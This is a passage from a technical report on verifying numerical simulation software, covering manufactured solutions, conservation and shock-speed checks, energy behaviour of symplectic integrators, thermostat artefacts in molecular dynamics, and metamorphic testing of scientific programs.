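Salari and Knupp claim that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. This excludes mistakes like the averaged source term in the refinement example, which increases the error without changing the order. A tester could still catch that one by dividing each error by h², since the result would be five times the predicted value. Predicting that value is easy for a rod but much harder for an aircraft.

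### How close a pass comes to a theorem

Roache claimed in a 2002 paper, *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, that the method gives verifications "with a theorem-like quality" and a clear point at which the work is complete. Salari and Knupp's report has the same title.

The argument for the claim starts from the idea that code verification is pure mathematics, so a test problem need not be realistic. Differentiation ensures that the chosen function exactly solves the altered equations. If that function exercises every term, a mistake in any term should change the computed answer, and refining the grid should expose it, because the discretisation error shrinks at a known rate. A program that converges to the chosen function at the formal order is therefore free of such mistakes. This should hold for other problems too, since the program solves them with the same code.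 More tests on simpler problems may then build a user's confidence, but the verification is finished until someone changes the code.

Roache accepts that logicians would not call this a proof, and settles for "convincing demonstration". Roache's concern is partly practical, because opponents of projects such as nuclear waste stores have argued that nobody can prove the underlying programs correct. Roache replies that engineers could do nothing at all by that standard.

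The weakest step is generalizing from the tested problem to all others, because a program might contain a line that behaves differently outside the range of values the test covered. Such lines are common in production programs, although Roache, in an earlier paper, thought it would take "some strange coding" to undo a passed test, such as a limit on a parameter that the test never reached. Turbulence models, for example, are full of abrupt switches and functions that pick the larger or smaller of two values. A smooth manufactured solution may use only one side of each switch.

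A program with ten independent on/off options has 1,024 possible combinations, and passing tests cover only the combinations that the tester ran. Roy and colleagues listed what their tests had not verified, including uneven grids, changes over time and variable viscosity. Roache sees the number of combinations as a reason to use manufactured solutions. If a program has 100 combinations that the tester cannot separate, one manufactured solution could replace ten simple exact solutions and cut the number of grid studies from 1,000 to 100.

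Testers can also check options separately if they know the code well enough to show that the options do not affect one another. Knupp and Ober (2008), in *A Code Verification Checklist*, propose a more modest approach in which project teams list the features their application needs, record which passed tests cover each one, and score the coverage from 0 to 3. The whole program gets the score of its least tested feature. Testing every valid combination in a commercial program would be "a huge effort", but teams that write software for one application need only test the combinations it uses.

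#### Boundaries and shocks

The simplest way to run a manufactured solution is to give the program the exact values at the edges of the grid. This skips the program's own routines for walls, inlets and outlets, so the test can't find mistakes in them. Choudhary, Roy and colleagues tested these routines in *Code verification of boundary conditions for compressible and incompressible computational fluid dynamics* (2016) by choosing functions that already satisfy each boundary condition. At a frictionless wall, for example, the chosen flow must have no velocity into the wall. They also found that tests on flat boundaries, or on boundaries made up only of six-sided cells, can miss mistakes that show up on curved boundaries with a mixture of cell shapes.

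Shock waves are harder to test because the method relies on smooth functions. In 2004 Roy called solutions with jumps an open research issue. Roache's simplest suggestion is to test the shock routines separately on frictionless flows with known shocks, which assumes that the routines work the same way once friction is added. Later researchers have manufactured solutions with jumps by dividing the region at each jump and calculating the source term separately on each side.

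#### Mistakes in the source term

A test that uses a manufactured solution depends on a correct source term. The physicist William Rider told Roache that these terms are hard to produce, are prone to error and need extensive debugging. Roache acknowledges the work involved but considers traditional methods more prone to error.

Most mistakes in a source term cause false alarms. If the tester makes an algebra mistake, a correct program will converge to something other than the chosen function, and the tester will investigate. In a subtler case, one group's algebra software wrote double-precision code with single-precision constants, which corrupted the results. Comparing the wrong quantities can also cause a false alarm. Some programs store the average value over each cell instead of the value at its centre, and the two differ by about (h²/24)u″. If the tester compares these averages with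 the exact values at the cell centres, a third-order program will appear to be second-order.

A mistake that appears in both the source term and the program is more dangerous. Suppose the rod program's author believed the equation was −ku″ = f and also used it to derive the source term. The program would then converge to sin(πx) at second order, even with k = 1 + x, and the test would not reveal the missing term. The tester therefore needs to derive the source term from the intended equations, independently of the code.

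#### What counts as a pass

Roache allows a program whose observed order differs from its formal order to count as verified at the observed order, although a match gives much more confidence. This is reasonable. One radiation program, for example, converged at second order when an analysis of a simpler one-dimensional problem had suggested third. But the rule could also excuse a mistake. Roy and colleagues found a gradient error that made a second-order scheme first-order, and a tester who accepted the lower order would have left the error in place.

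Slow or fragile programs can also pass a test with a manufactured solution. Roache does not regard faults that affect only speed as verification issues, and Roy and colleagues note that the method cannot test a program's efficiency, robustness or stability. Engineers who need these properties have to test for them separately.

### Generating the solutions automatically

Programmers have automated much of the work of deriving source terms. Carnes (2013), in *Verification Testing for Sierra Mechanics*, described manufactured solutions at Sandia that use automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to a program step by step. Sandia's developers run them as regression tests, which they repeat to check that code changes have not broken anything. The developers of PISM, a widely used ice sheet model, also run manufactured solutions daily. *Code-Verification Techniques for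 an Arbitrary-Depth Electromagnetic Slot Model* (2025) cites manufactured solutions for turbulence, hypersonic gas flow, burning heat shields and plasmas.

Burg's *Code Verification Using the Residual Formulation of the Method of Manufactured Solutions* describes a version of the test that takes less computation because it does not need a full solution. The program starts from the exact solution, and the tester checks only the first residual, which should shrink at the formal order as the grid is refined. In the faulty rod program, the residual would tend to π cos(πx) instead of zero, so this test would catch the missing term. Roache finds the test useful for locating mistakes but unconvincing as verification, because the program never has to produce a solution.

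*GAV* (2026) trains a model on existing simulation data to produce new functions that resemble it, derives a source term for each function, and uses the resulting problems to test programs written by an AI agent. Unlike Roache's functions, these are meant to look like the problems that the agent's program will have to solve. They are therefore useful for measuring accuracy on such problems, but they may not exercise every term as strongly as a deliberately unrealistic function would.

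*MOOSEnger* (2026) uses ten manufactured solutions to test whether an AI agent can correctly set up simulations in MOOSE, an engineering simulation framework. The agent has to choose the right equations, material properties and boundary conditions, so the test covers the input as well as the program. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) uses manufactured solutions, refinement tests and comparisons with published results to check a collection of numerical programs before using them to train a language model.

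AI agents can also write the tests. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that writes the code for a manufactured solution and its source term, then runs the refinement study. This removes much of the labour that Rider complained about. But if the same agent also writes the program being tested, it may misread the equation the same way in both the program and the test, and the incorrect program will pass.

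## Conservation laws and other properties of a single run

Refinement tests and manufactured solutions need specially designed runs, but an ordinary run can also reveal errors, because every solution of the equations has properties that a tester can check. The most useful of these are *conserved quantities*, which are totals, such as mass or energy, that the equations keep constant or change only by known amounts. If a closed tank of water starts with 2 kg of dissolved salt, it must still hold 2 kg after an hour of simulated stirring. To check this, a tester only has to add up the salt in all the grid cells.

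### Why the total can be exact

Many programs conserve such totals almost to the last digit because of the way they calculate. Consider salt that water carries along a pipe. A *finite-volume* scheme divides the pipe into cells of width Δx, stores the average concentration uᵢ in each cell, and computes the *flux* at each boundary between cells, which is the amount of salt that crosses it per unit time. If Fᵢ is the flux through the left side of cell i and Fᵢ₊₁ the flux through its right side, the new average after a time step Δt is

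uᵢ − (Δt/Δx)(Fᵢ₊₁ − Fᵢ)

In a pipe with three cells, the amounts of salt therefore change by Δt(F₁ − F₂), Δt(F₂ − F₃) and Δt(F₃ − F₄). These add up to Δt(F₁ − F₄) because whatever leaves one cell enters the next, so the total changes only by what crosses the ends of the pipe. In a periodic domain, where the right end joins the left, F₁ equals F₄ and the total stays constant apart from rounding.

A conservation check finds mistakes that stop the fluxes from cancelling in the total, such as a loop that skips a cell, a leak at a wall, or two neighbouring cells that use different values for the flux between them. But the fluxes cancel whether or not their values are correct, so passing the check is no evidence that the program has calculated them properly.

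### A shock that never moves

Burgers' equation without friction is uₜ + uuₓ = 0. Where u is smooth, this is the same as uₜ + (½u²)ₓ = 0, in which ½u² is the flux. Abgrall (2023), in *A personal discussion on conservation, and how to formulate it*, gives the example of a sine wave, sin(πx), which stops being smooth at t = 1/π and develops a jump, or shock. The first form has no meaning at the jump because u has no slope there. The second still makes sense as a statement that the total of u over an interval changes only by the flux through its ends.

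Suppose u is 1 to the left of a jump and 0 to the right. The flux is ½ on the left and 0 on the right, so the total of u must grow by ½ per unit time. Each unit of distance the jump moves to the right adds 1 to the total, so the jump must move right at a speed of ½.

Now suppose that a programmer codes the first form with an upwind difference, which compares each cell with the neighbour that the flow comes from. The new value is

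uᵢ − (Δt/Δx) uᵢ(uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁)

To the left of the jump, each cell has the same value as its neighbour, so the bracket is zero. To the right, uᵢ is zero. No cell changes, so the shock stands still on every grid. A refinement test would not reveal the error, because all the grids agree. A smooth manufactured solution would not reveal it either, because this scheme converges correctly where u is smooth. But the total should have grown by 0.5 by t = 1, and it has not grown.

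Applying the same upwind difference to the second form gives uᵢ − (Δt/Δx)(½uᵢ² − ½uᵢ₋₁²). In the first step the cell just ahead of the jump gains Δt/(2Δx), so the total grows by Δt/2, as it should.

In most cases the wrong shock still moves, so the mistake is harder to see. In *The importance of conservation form*, LeVeque (2023) runs both schemes on a jump from 3 to 1. *Homework 6 solutions*, a set of course answers, measures the speed of a jump from 2 to 1, where the correct speed is 1.5.

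| Grid points | Speed, conservative scheme | Speed, non-conservative scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.508 | 1.349 |
| 128 | 1.496 | 1.339 |
| 256 | 1.490 | 1.373 |
| 512 | 1.497 | 1.370 |

The non-conservative shock is about 9% too slow on the finest grid, and refining the grid does not bring its speed any closer to 1.5. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might take 1.37 for the correct speed. Checking the total of u exposes the error, because the total should grow by 1.5 per unit time but grows by only about 1.37.

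Peter Lax and Burton Wendroff published the theorem behind this difference in 1960. It covers schemes that update each cell by a difference of fluxes, as the finite-volume scheme does. The numerical flux must depend continuously on the values in nearby cells and must equal the exact flux when those values are all the same. The theorem does not guarantee that the computed solutions converge, but if they stay bounded and do converge as the grid is refined, their limit is a *weak solution*, which has the right totals over every interval even if it contains jumps.

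Hou and LeFloch (1994), in *Why nonconservative schemes converge to wrong solutions*, found that non-conservative schemes converge to the solution of a different equation, which has an extra source term. For the shock that stands still, this term removes ½ unit of u per unit time at the jump, exactly the amount missing from the total. They warn that the error can be small at first, and so hard to detect, but generally grows with time. LeFloch (2008), in *Why many theories of shock waves are necessary*, extended the result to systems of equations and found that the extra term lies on the shocks and is usually small. Abgrall points out that it might even be zero, so a non-conservative scheme is not necessarily wrong. Such schemes remain attractive because engineers often want to work directly with pressure and velocity, which are not conserved.

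### The right total with the wrong answer

The equation uₜ + auₓ = 0 describes a profile that moves at speed a without changing shape. Suppose the domain is periodic with length 1, and the programmer typed 1.1 for a speed that should be 1. The fluxes are all 10% too large, but they still cancel between neighbouring cells, so the program conserves mass to within rounding error. By t = 5 the program's profile has gone round the domain five and a half times instead of five. If the profile is a sine wave of wavelength 1, it has peaks where there should be troughs. A program that never updated u would also pass the conservation check.

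A program can also conserve the wrong quantity. Multiplying Burgers' equation by 3u² gives (u³)ₜ + (¾u⁴)ₓ = 0, which is equally valid where u is smooth. Abgrall uses this change of variable to show that shocks then travel at different speeds. A scheme built on it conserves the total of u³ exactly, but a jump from u = 1 to u = 0 moves at speed ¾ instead of ½. The choice of conserved quantity has to come from the physics, because the equations for smooth solutions do not determine it. In a gas, the conserved quantities are mass, momentum and energy.

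More than one weak solution can have the right total. If u starts at −1 on the left and 1 on the right, the two sides move apart in the true solution and a smooth ramp forms between them. Because the flux ½u² is ½ on both sides, a scheme in flux form may instead leave the jump where it is. The total of u is zero in both cases. To rule out the wrong solution, mathematicians add a condition modelled on the second law of thermodynamics, which for Burgers' equation can be written (u²)ₜ + (⅔u³)ₓ ≤ 0. It requires the total of u² in a fixed interval around the jump to fall by at least 4/3 per unit time. The total of u² falls at exactly that rate in the true solution, but does not change if the jump stays in place.

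### Bounds, symmetry and forced totals

Densities, pressures and concentrations cannot be negative, and many other quantities, such as the temperature of the cooling rod, must stay within known bounds. A tester can also check a single run for symmetry. If the rod and its starting temperatures are symmetric about the midpoint, the later temperatures must be too. An off-by-one index at one end will usually break this symmetry, but a wrong diffusivity will not.

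Checks on bounds can reject correct programs. Sergei Godunov proved in the 1950s that a linear scheme that never creates new high or low points can be at most first-order accurate. For example, when a block of cells with concentration 1, surrounded by zeros, moves half a cell in one time step, a standard second-order scheme gives 1.125 in the block's front cell and −0.125 in the cell just behind the block. Both values are impossible, but the program has no coding mistake.

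Programmers sometimes deal with this by replacing negative values with zero. That adds mass, which a conservation check will detect. Some also multiply every value by whatever factor restores the correct total. The total is then always right, so checking it can't reveal errors. Suppose someone did this to the shock that stands still, on a domain from −1 to 1 with the jump at 0. At t = 1 the total should be 1.5, but it is 1 before the correction. Multiplying by 1.5 corrects the total but leaves the shock in the wrong place, with u now equal to 1.5 behind it. A check on bounds would catch this, since u should never exceed 1. It is better to record the factor before applying it, because a correct program needs a factor close to 1, and closer still on finer grids.

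### Good energy, wrong positions

Programs that simulate planets or molecules compute positions and velocities step by step, and the total energy should stay constant. A simple example is a mass on a spring that obeys x″ = −x. Euler's method updates the position using the old velocity and the velocity using the old position. This multiplies the energy by 1 + Δt² at every step. With Δt = 0.1, the energy grows by 87% in one oscillation, which an energy check would detect.

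Most molecular programs use *symplectic* methods, which preserve a geometric property of the exact motion. For the mass on a spring, a region of possible starting positions and velocities, plotted on a graph, may change shape over time but keeps the same area. Velocity Verlet is a common symplectic method. With the same time step, and the mass released from rest, the computed energy stays between the starting value and 0.25% below it, however long the run.

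*Testing for physical validity in molecular simulations* (Merz and Shirts, 2018) explains why. A symplectic method follows a slightly different energy formula, the *shadow Hamiltonian*, which differs from the true one by an amount proportional to Δt². For the spring, the shadow energy is ½v² + ½(1 − Δt²/4)x², and velocity Verlet keeps it exactly constant. The simulated mass behaves like a real mass on a slightly different spring, oscillating about 0.042% too fast. After about 1,200 oscillations it is at one end of its path when it should be at the other, but its energy is still within 0.25% of the correct value.

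In 1988 Zhong Ge and Jerrold Marsden proved a theorem about symplectic methods for systems in which energy is essentially the only conserved quantity. If such a method with a fixed time step also conserved energy exactly, it would follow the true path exactly and could be wrong only about when the system reaches each point. Practical methods can't do that for difficult problems, so a correct symplectic program will show a small energy error, and a tester who demanded exact conservation would reject it. It makes more sense to check that the error stays bounded and shrinks to a quarter when the time step is halved.

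### The flying ice cube

In a simulation of molecules, the temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy. Experiments usually take place at a fixed temperature, so simulators use a *thermostat*, an algorithm that adjusts the velocities to keep the temperature near a target. The simplest one multiplies all the velocities by the same factor after every step, so that the total kinetic energy matches the target temperature. Berendsen's thermostat, long one of the most popular, also rescales the velocities but moves the temperature toward the target gradually.

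According to the *equipartition theorem*, the molecules also share the energy so that each independent kind of motion has the same average kinetic energy, ½k_BT, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. In the 1990s researchers found that these two thermostats can violate the theorem by draining energy from fast motions, such as the vibration of chemical bonds, into slow ones, such as the drift of the whole system. *The good, the bad and the user in soft matter simulations* (2016) explains that the molecules eventually freeze internally while the system flies through space, which is why researchers named the effect the "flying ice cube".

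Braun, Moosavi and Smit (2018), in *Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms*, traced the cause with a single two-atom molecule that moves along its own bond. The whole molecule drifts while its bond vibrates. Vibration turns kinetic energy into energy stored in the bond and back, while the drift energy is always kinetic. Suppose the target for the total kinetic energy is 1, the drift has 0.5 and the vibration has 0.8. If the thermostat acts when the bond stores no energy, it divides both by 1.3, leaving 0.385 and 0.615. Suppose it acts again when the bond stores 0.231 of the vibration's energy. The kinetic energy is then too low, so the thermostat multiplies it by 1.3. The drift returns to 0.5, but the thermostat doesn't increase the stored energy, so the vibration has only 0.731. The total kinetic energy is 1 after both adjustments, but the vibration has permanently lost energy.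 Repeating this many times moves all the kinetic energy into the drift.

Braun and colleagues also simulated 50 ethane molecules. With simple rescaling and with Berendsen's thermostat, the molecules moved and rotated too much and vibrated too little. With four other thermostats, and with no thermostat, the energy was divided correctly among these motions. One of the four also rescales the velocities, but each time it draws a new target kinetic energy at random from the correct distribution. With simple rescaling, the effect disappeared only when the time step was more than a thousand times shorter than usual.

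A faulty thermostat can seriously distort a simulation's results. In 2007 Amirjalayer, Tafipolsky and Schmid reported that simulated benzene diffused through a porous crystal called MOF-5 about ten times faster when the crystal's atoms were held fixed than when they could move. Other researchers often cited this result as a reason to doubt simulations with rigid crystals. Braun and colleagues reproduced it with Berendsen's thermostat, but the difference vanished with two correct thermostats. They think many of the thousands of other studies that used the faulty thermostats probably contain errors too, though nobody can tell how many.

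### Physical validation tests

The simplest thermostat forces a program's total kinetic energy to the correct value, so the program passes any check on that total. Merz and Shirts therefore designed tests of how the energy fluctuates and how it is distributed among the molecules.

One test repeats a simulation without a thermostat at shorter and shorter time steps. Halving the step should cut the fluctuations in the total energy to a quarter. Merz and Shirts tried this on 1,000 argon atoms. To save time, molecular programs ignore the forces between atoms that are further apart than a cutoff distance, here 1 nanometre. When the program dropped the interaction abruptly at the cutoff, the fluctuations did not depend on the time step at all. When it shifted the energy to reach zero at the cutoff but left a jump in the force, the fluctuations shrank as expected until the step was about a quarter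 of a femtosecond. Only the version that reduced the force smoothly to zero passed at every time step. A failed test does not identify the cause, which may be a coding mistake or an unsuitable setting.

Another test compares the distribution of the kinetic energy with the theoretical one. In simulations of 900 water molecules at 300 K, the Berendsen and random-rescaling thermostats both gave the right average temperature. But with Berendsen's, the kinetic energy fluctuated too little, by the amount expected at about 220 K. The chance of such a poor match in a correct simulation was below 10⁻⁸². In the later *Accelerating Replica Exchange Molecular Dynamics*, simulations kept the average temperature within 0.4% of a 310 K target, but the distribution of the kinetic energy also departed from theory.

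The equipartition test calculates separate temperatures for the movement, rotation and internal motion of the molecules. Merz and Shirts used it on eight alcohols, from methanol to octanol, to find out why different thermostats gave different values for the heat needed to vaporise them. In the gas simulations the total temperature was 298 K with every thermostat, but Berendsen's left the internal motions too cold (the flying ice cube effect) and random rescaling left them too hot. Braun and colleagues had found that random rescaling shared energy correctly in ethane. The results probably differ because the ethane molecules collided, which spreads energy among the different motions, while Merz and Shirts had switched off all forces between the alcohol molecules. A thermostat that works in one simulation may therefore fail in another. For the alcohol gases, only a method that gives each atom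 its own random pushes shared the energy about as well as the liquid simulations did.

None of these tests checks whether the forces are right. If someone typed the wrong strength for the attraction between argon atoms, the program would still conserve energy and distribute it correctly, but it would be simulating the wrong substance. Similarly, the advection program conserves mass even when its speed is wrong.

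The tests can also be too strict. An average temperature that is 0.5 K off may pass with 1,000 samples and fail badly with 10,000, even if the difference is too small to matter. For everyday use, Merz and Shirts suggest simply checking whether the average and the spread lie within two or three standard errors of their expected values. Since 2018, every major release of GROMACS, a widely used molecular simulation program, has had to pass a set of these tests. *physical_validation* (Merz, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes the software that lets users run them on their own simulations.

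The correct distribution of quantities such as potential energy is generally unknown, so the package compares two runs at different temperatures. Theory predicts how the ratio of their energy distributions depends on the temperature difference. Merz and Shirts ran water at 300 K and 308 K and estimated the temperature difference from the ratio. With random rescaling, the estimates agreed with the true 8 K. With Berendsen's thermostat, they ranged from 12.3 to 16.6 K.

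## Metamorphic relations between runs

Physics also determines how the results of different runs must compare. A tester may not know the temperature halfway along a rod after an hour, but if the rod is turned end for end, the computed temperatures must be reversed too. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) turned this idea into a general method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers usually set aside a test that found nothing wrong, although its output can suggest a new test. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route from x to y through a network has length 34. A large network has too many routes to check this directly, but the tester can ask for the shortest route from y to x, which must also have length 34 if every link is equally long in both directions. The reversed query, along with queries for parts of the route, exposed a mistake in their example program.

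A *metamorphic relation* is a known relation between the outputs of two or more runs whose inputs are related. The tester starts from a *source input*, changes it to make a *follow-up input*, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. The tester doesn't need to know either correct output in advance. A conserved quantity, by contrast, can be checked within a single run.

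### Three relations for the cooling rod

If the ends of the rod stay at 0 °C, the heat equation gives three relations between runs. Doubling every starting temperature doubles every later temperature. Mirroring the starting temperatures mirrors the later ones. Running to time t and then starting a new run of length s from the result gives the same temperatures as a single run to t + s. The simple scheme from the start of this report satisfies all three apart from rounding error, because each new temperature is a weighted sum of old ones, the left and right neighbours have equal weights, and every step uses the same weights.

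The table shows how four faulty versions of the program would fare.

| Mistake in the program | Double the start | Mirror the start | Stop and restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a fixed amount of heat everywhere at each step | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Overwrites old temperatures too early | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Takes one time step too many | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Uses 1.1 times the true diffusivity | Passes | Passes | Passes |

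The extra time step shows up on restarting because two runs take two extra steps and a single run takes only one. When the program overwrites temperatures too early, it updates each point using the new temperature of its left neighbour and the old temperature of its right neighbour. For a rod with three interior points at 100, 0 and 0 °C, and λ = αΔt/Δx² = ¼, the correct program gives 50, 25 and 0 °C after one step. The faulty one gives 50, 12.5 and 3.1 °C, and from the mirrored start it gives 0, 25 and 56.3 °C, which is not the mirror image of its first result.

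No relation in the table detects the wrong diffusivity, because the heat equation has these three properties for every value of α. A program that uses 1.1α correctly solves the problem for a different metal, so its answers are wrong for this one. When the peak temperature of a rod with a sine-shaped profile should have fallen from 100 °C to 50 °C, the program gives 46.7 °C.

Adding a relation that involves α may not expose the error. Doubling α and halving the simulated time should leave the output unchanged, and this relation holds even with the erroneous factor of 1.1, because the factor multiplies α in both runs. The relation would catch a program that added 0.1 to α instead. To catch the factor, a tester needs at least one run with a known answer, such as the exact decay of a sine wave or a manufactured solution.

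On a fine grid, the premature overwriting becomes much the same mistake. If λ stays fixed as the grid is refined, the program converges to the solution for a diffusivity of α/(1 − λ), which is a third too high when λ is ¼. The difference between left and right shrinks in proportion to Δx, so a tester who allows some tolerance might find the fault on a coarse grid and miss it on a fine one.

Even for simple functions, a wrong routine can satisfy a metamorphic relation. A common test of a sine routine checks that sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, but a routine that returned the cosine by mistake would also pass.

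### A plate that stopped heating too soon

Chen, Feng and Tse (2002), in *Metamorphic Testing of Programs on Partial Differential Equations*, tested a program that computes the steady temperatures of a square plate whose four edges are held at fixed temperatures. The program repeats its calculation until the largest temperature change at any point is small enough. They changed one variable name in the lines that record this maximum. The recorded maximum could then drop to zero while the temperatures were still changing, so the program stopped too early. On the two coarsest grids, the faulty program gave exactly the same results as the correct one.

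They first tried three special cases with predictable results: equal temperatures on all four edges, a plate with one line of symmetry, and a plate with two. The faulty program passed all three. They then compared results from different grids. If refining a grid never increases the error, the temperature at a point on a coarse grid cannot lie strictly between the temperatures there on two finer grids, because one of the finer results would then be further from the true value than the coarse one. The faulty program violated this relation at four of the nine points they checked, although the errors were only 0.2% to 0.7%.

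The study had a single fault, and simpler checks would have found it. An ordinary refinement test would have failed at all nine points, because the temperature changed more between the last two grids than between the previous two, when the change should have shrunk to about a quarter. The correct temperature at the centre is also known. If the tester rotates the edge temperatures by quarter turns and adds the four solutions, every edge has the same total, so the centre temperature must equal the average of the four edge temperatures. That average was 190, but the program gave 188.66 on the finest grid.

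The relation can also reject a correct program. Two parts of the error may happen to cancel on a coarse grid, making the result there more accurate than on finer grids.

### Real programs in biology

In *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (2009), Chen, Ho and colleagues tested GNLab, which simulates how genes switch one another on and off. Its input is a network in which each link has a weight from −1 (strong repression) to 1 (strong activation). They wrote ten relations. For example, adding an unconnected gene should not affect the others, and adding a link of weight zero should change nothing. They ran each relation on a random network, a yeast network of 477 genes and a network of 1,306 genes from the bacterium *E. coli*.

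The original program failed the zero-weight relation on all three networks because its formula for converting a weight into the strength of an effect gave a small effect even at zero. This was a real design fault, not a planted one or a typing error.

The researchers also made nine versions with seeded faults. The zero-weight relation failed for all nine, but it also failed for the original, so these failures are little evidence that it detects faults. Of the other relations, the one that raised the weight of a link exposed faults in five of the nine versions. The four relations that added or removed a gene exposed none. Relations that seem equally reasonable can differ greatly in how many faults they find.

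Giannoulatou, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard*, tested BWA, Bowtie and Bowtie2, three widely used programs that find where millions of short DNA fragments, called reads, belong in the human genome. One of the nine relations they tested was that shuffling the reads in the input file should not change where the program places them. Bowtie and Bowtie2 satisfied this relation, but BWA violated it on every data set, simulated or real.

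The cause was the treatment of reads that fit equally well in several places. BWA picks one of the places at random but always starts its random number generator from the same seed, so repeating a run on the same file would never have revealed the problem. When the reads are in a different order, each gets a different random number. This changed the number of genetic variants that a standard program later found in the data. Bowtie and Bowtie2 restart the generator for each read, using the read's own name, letters and quality scores. They therefore failed a different relation, in which raising the quality scores should have changed nothing.

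All three programs also failed two other relations, one that reversed the direction of the reads and one that lengthened each read by 20 letters. After investigating, the researchers decided that a correct program did not need to satisfy either, because the programs expect paired reads to point in particular directions and a longer read may fit better somewhere else. Both failures were false alarms, caused by testers misunderstanding what the programs were meant to do. The study seeded no faults, so it gives no detection rate.

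A failed relation also gives little help in locating a fault, because testers usually apply relations to whole programs. Tests of small pieces of code locate faults much more precisely, where known outputs exist. *Unit Tests of Scientific Software* (Peng, Lin and Niu, 2020) examined the tests for SWMM, a storm-water model that the US Environmental Protection Agency has maintained since 1971. Its developers had written 1,458 such tests, which ran 54% of the code.

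### Judging whether a set of relations is good enough

Testers usually judge a set of relations by seeding many faults and counting how many it finds. The *mutation score* is the number of faulty versions found divided by the number that behave differently from the original. Standard tools make these versions automatically with small edits, such as changing a plus to a minus. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* that these edits leave out many typical scientific mistakes, such as a less accurate scheme or a badly chosen parameter.

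In one study, researchers had three AI language models write 292 faulty versions of 12 small programs, one of which solved the heat equation in one dimension. A standard tool produced 1,250 faulty versions of the same programs, but these included only 15 of the 292. They then tried five kinds of relation on each program, covering conservation, steady increase or decrease, convergence, the path of a solution over time, and the ranking of more and less accurate results.

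The average score over the 60 combinations of program and relation was only 0.104. The score was zero for 45 combinations, though six of the 60 had no relation to run. The average was 0.275 when the kind of relation matched the kind of fault and 0.061 otherwise. In three of the programs, no relation found a fault. The study missed all four targets set in advance, including one for a large difference between matched and unmatched relations. With only 12 programs, it had about a 50% chance of missing that target if the true difference had just reached it.

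A score of 0.275 means that about 73% of the faulty programs pass. If a program has a 20% chance of being wrong, passing lowers that chance only to about 15%. This assumes that the seeded faults resemble real ones, which is uncertain because language models wrote them. The same paper reports that relations designed for particular kinds of fault found 30 out of 30 real faults. But the study included only faults that some relation could detect, so this figure doesn't show how many faults a tester would miss.

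Whether a program passes also depends on the tolerance. A real fault in NumPy, a widely used Python library, set the last binary digit of every 32-bit random number to zero. The faulty version passed because the numbers still had the right average, range and distribution within the tolerance. A tolerance can also be too strict. A neural network trained to solve an equation gave a value of about 0.0005 at a boundary where the exact value was zero. This sound network failed with a tolerance of 0.0001 and passed with a tolerance of 0.001.

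Counting seeded faults is slow because the tester must run every faulty version. In *Metamorphic Coverage*, Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2026) propose a faster measure, which counts the lines of code that only one run of a pair executes. A fault in such a line affects only one of the outputs, so it is likely to break the relation. In tests of databases, compilers and logic solvers, these lines overlapped with the fixes for 50 of 64 known bugs, and counting seeded faults took 359 times as long as the new measure.

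It would work badly for many numerical programs. The cooling rod program executes the same lines whatever the starting temperatures, so all three relations would score zero, although each catches a fault in the table. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that a relation that scores zero can still find bugs, but they met no such case in their tests.

### Relations that hold only sometimes

Even the relations for the rod have limits, and a tester who overlooked them would report a fault in a correct program. If the rod's ends are held at 20 °C, doubling the starting temperatures does not double the later ones, because the rod settles at 20 °C in either case. The doubling relation also fails if the diffusivity varies with temperature.

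The problem is worse for *surrogates*, which are neural networks trained to imitate slow simulations. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, sets four conditions for using a relation. The relation must have a basis in physics or in how the software works. The changed input must meet the relation's assumptions. The boundaries and outputs must still correspond after the change. The tolerance must be larger than the error in measuring the violation.

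The researchers applied these conditions to a network that predicts flow past a cylinder. Mirroring the flow should mirror the prediction, but in the test data the cylinder was 7.2 mm off centre and the grid was not symmetric. The network failed the relation in all 180 trials, but the uneven grid might have caused the failures. The researchers then built a symmetric grid, on which the relation should hold exactly. The network failed on this grid too, with a difference about as large as the predicted flow itself. This shows that the network had not learned the symmetry, though the new grid had no cylinder and so was unlike anything in the training data.

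The fourth condition ruled out a strict check on conservation of mass. On the coarse grid, the formula for how much fluid appears or disappears gave a sizeable error even for the reference simulation, so the researchers could check only that the network's error was not much larger. For air flowing past a wing at close to the speed of sound, they rejected a similar relation outright because it assumes constant density, and the density typically varied by a factor of 2.25 across the flow.

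Satisfying these conditions prevents false alarms but does not make a relation sensitive to faults. The researchers seeded ten faults in the cylinder program and detected five. One fault multiplied the output by a factor from 1.1 to 4 and always went undetected, much like the wrong diffusivity in the rod. Another set the sideways velocity to zero. The relations always caught it when it affected up to 99% of the grid points, because the result then depended on how the points were numbered, but never when it affected every point, because a sideways velocity of zero everywhere is symmetric.

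### Where the relations come from

Finding metamorphic relations takes knowledge of the subject, as Chen, Cheung and Yiu conceded in 1998. Critics can fairly object that testers lack an oracle because they lack this knowledge.

People often know how an answer should change without knowing the answer. An engineer who cannot predict the temperatures along a rod still knows that turning the rod end to end reverses their order. Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists often write their own programs and know the subject well, but may be unfamiliar with good testing practice. Learning to write relations may be a small step for them. One relation can also check any number of inputs, as Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable*.

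This reply is convincing for relations as simple as the mirrored rod but weaker for complicated programs, as the two false alarms with DNA reads show. It also does not help if the person who writes the relations also wrote the program and misunderstood the equations, a limitation shared with manufactured solutions.

Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, propose finding metamorphic relations by searching automatically for changes to the input that leave a program's output the same. Their example program computes the kinetic energy of the ocean surface from a map of sea level whose opposite edges join up. One of its two versions ignores the join. Shifting the whole map sideways should not change the energy, but it generally does in the faulty version. A search that used only the faulty version would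 therefore miss the relation that exposes the fault. Hiremath and colleagues recognise that the relations they find may be hard to explain physically, but think that even unexplained ones could help to check later versions of a program against earlier ones.

Language models can suggest relations too. In the surrogate study, three models proposed 25 relations for the cylinder flow. A panel of models then applied the validity conditions and kept four, all of kinds the researchers already had.

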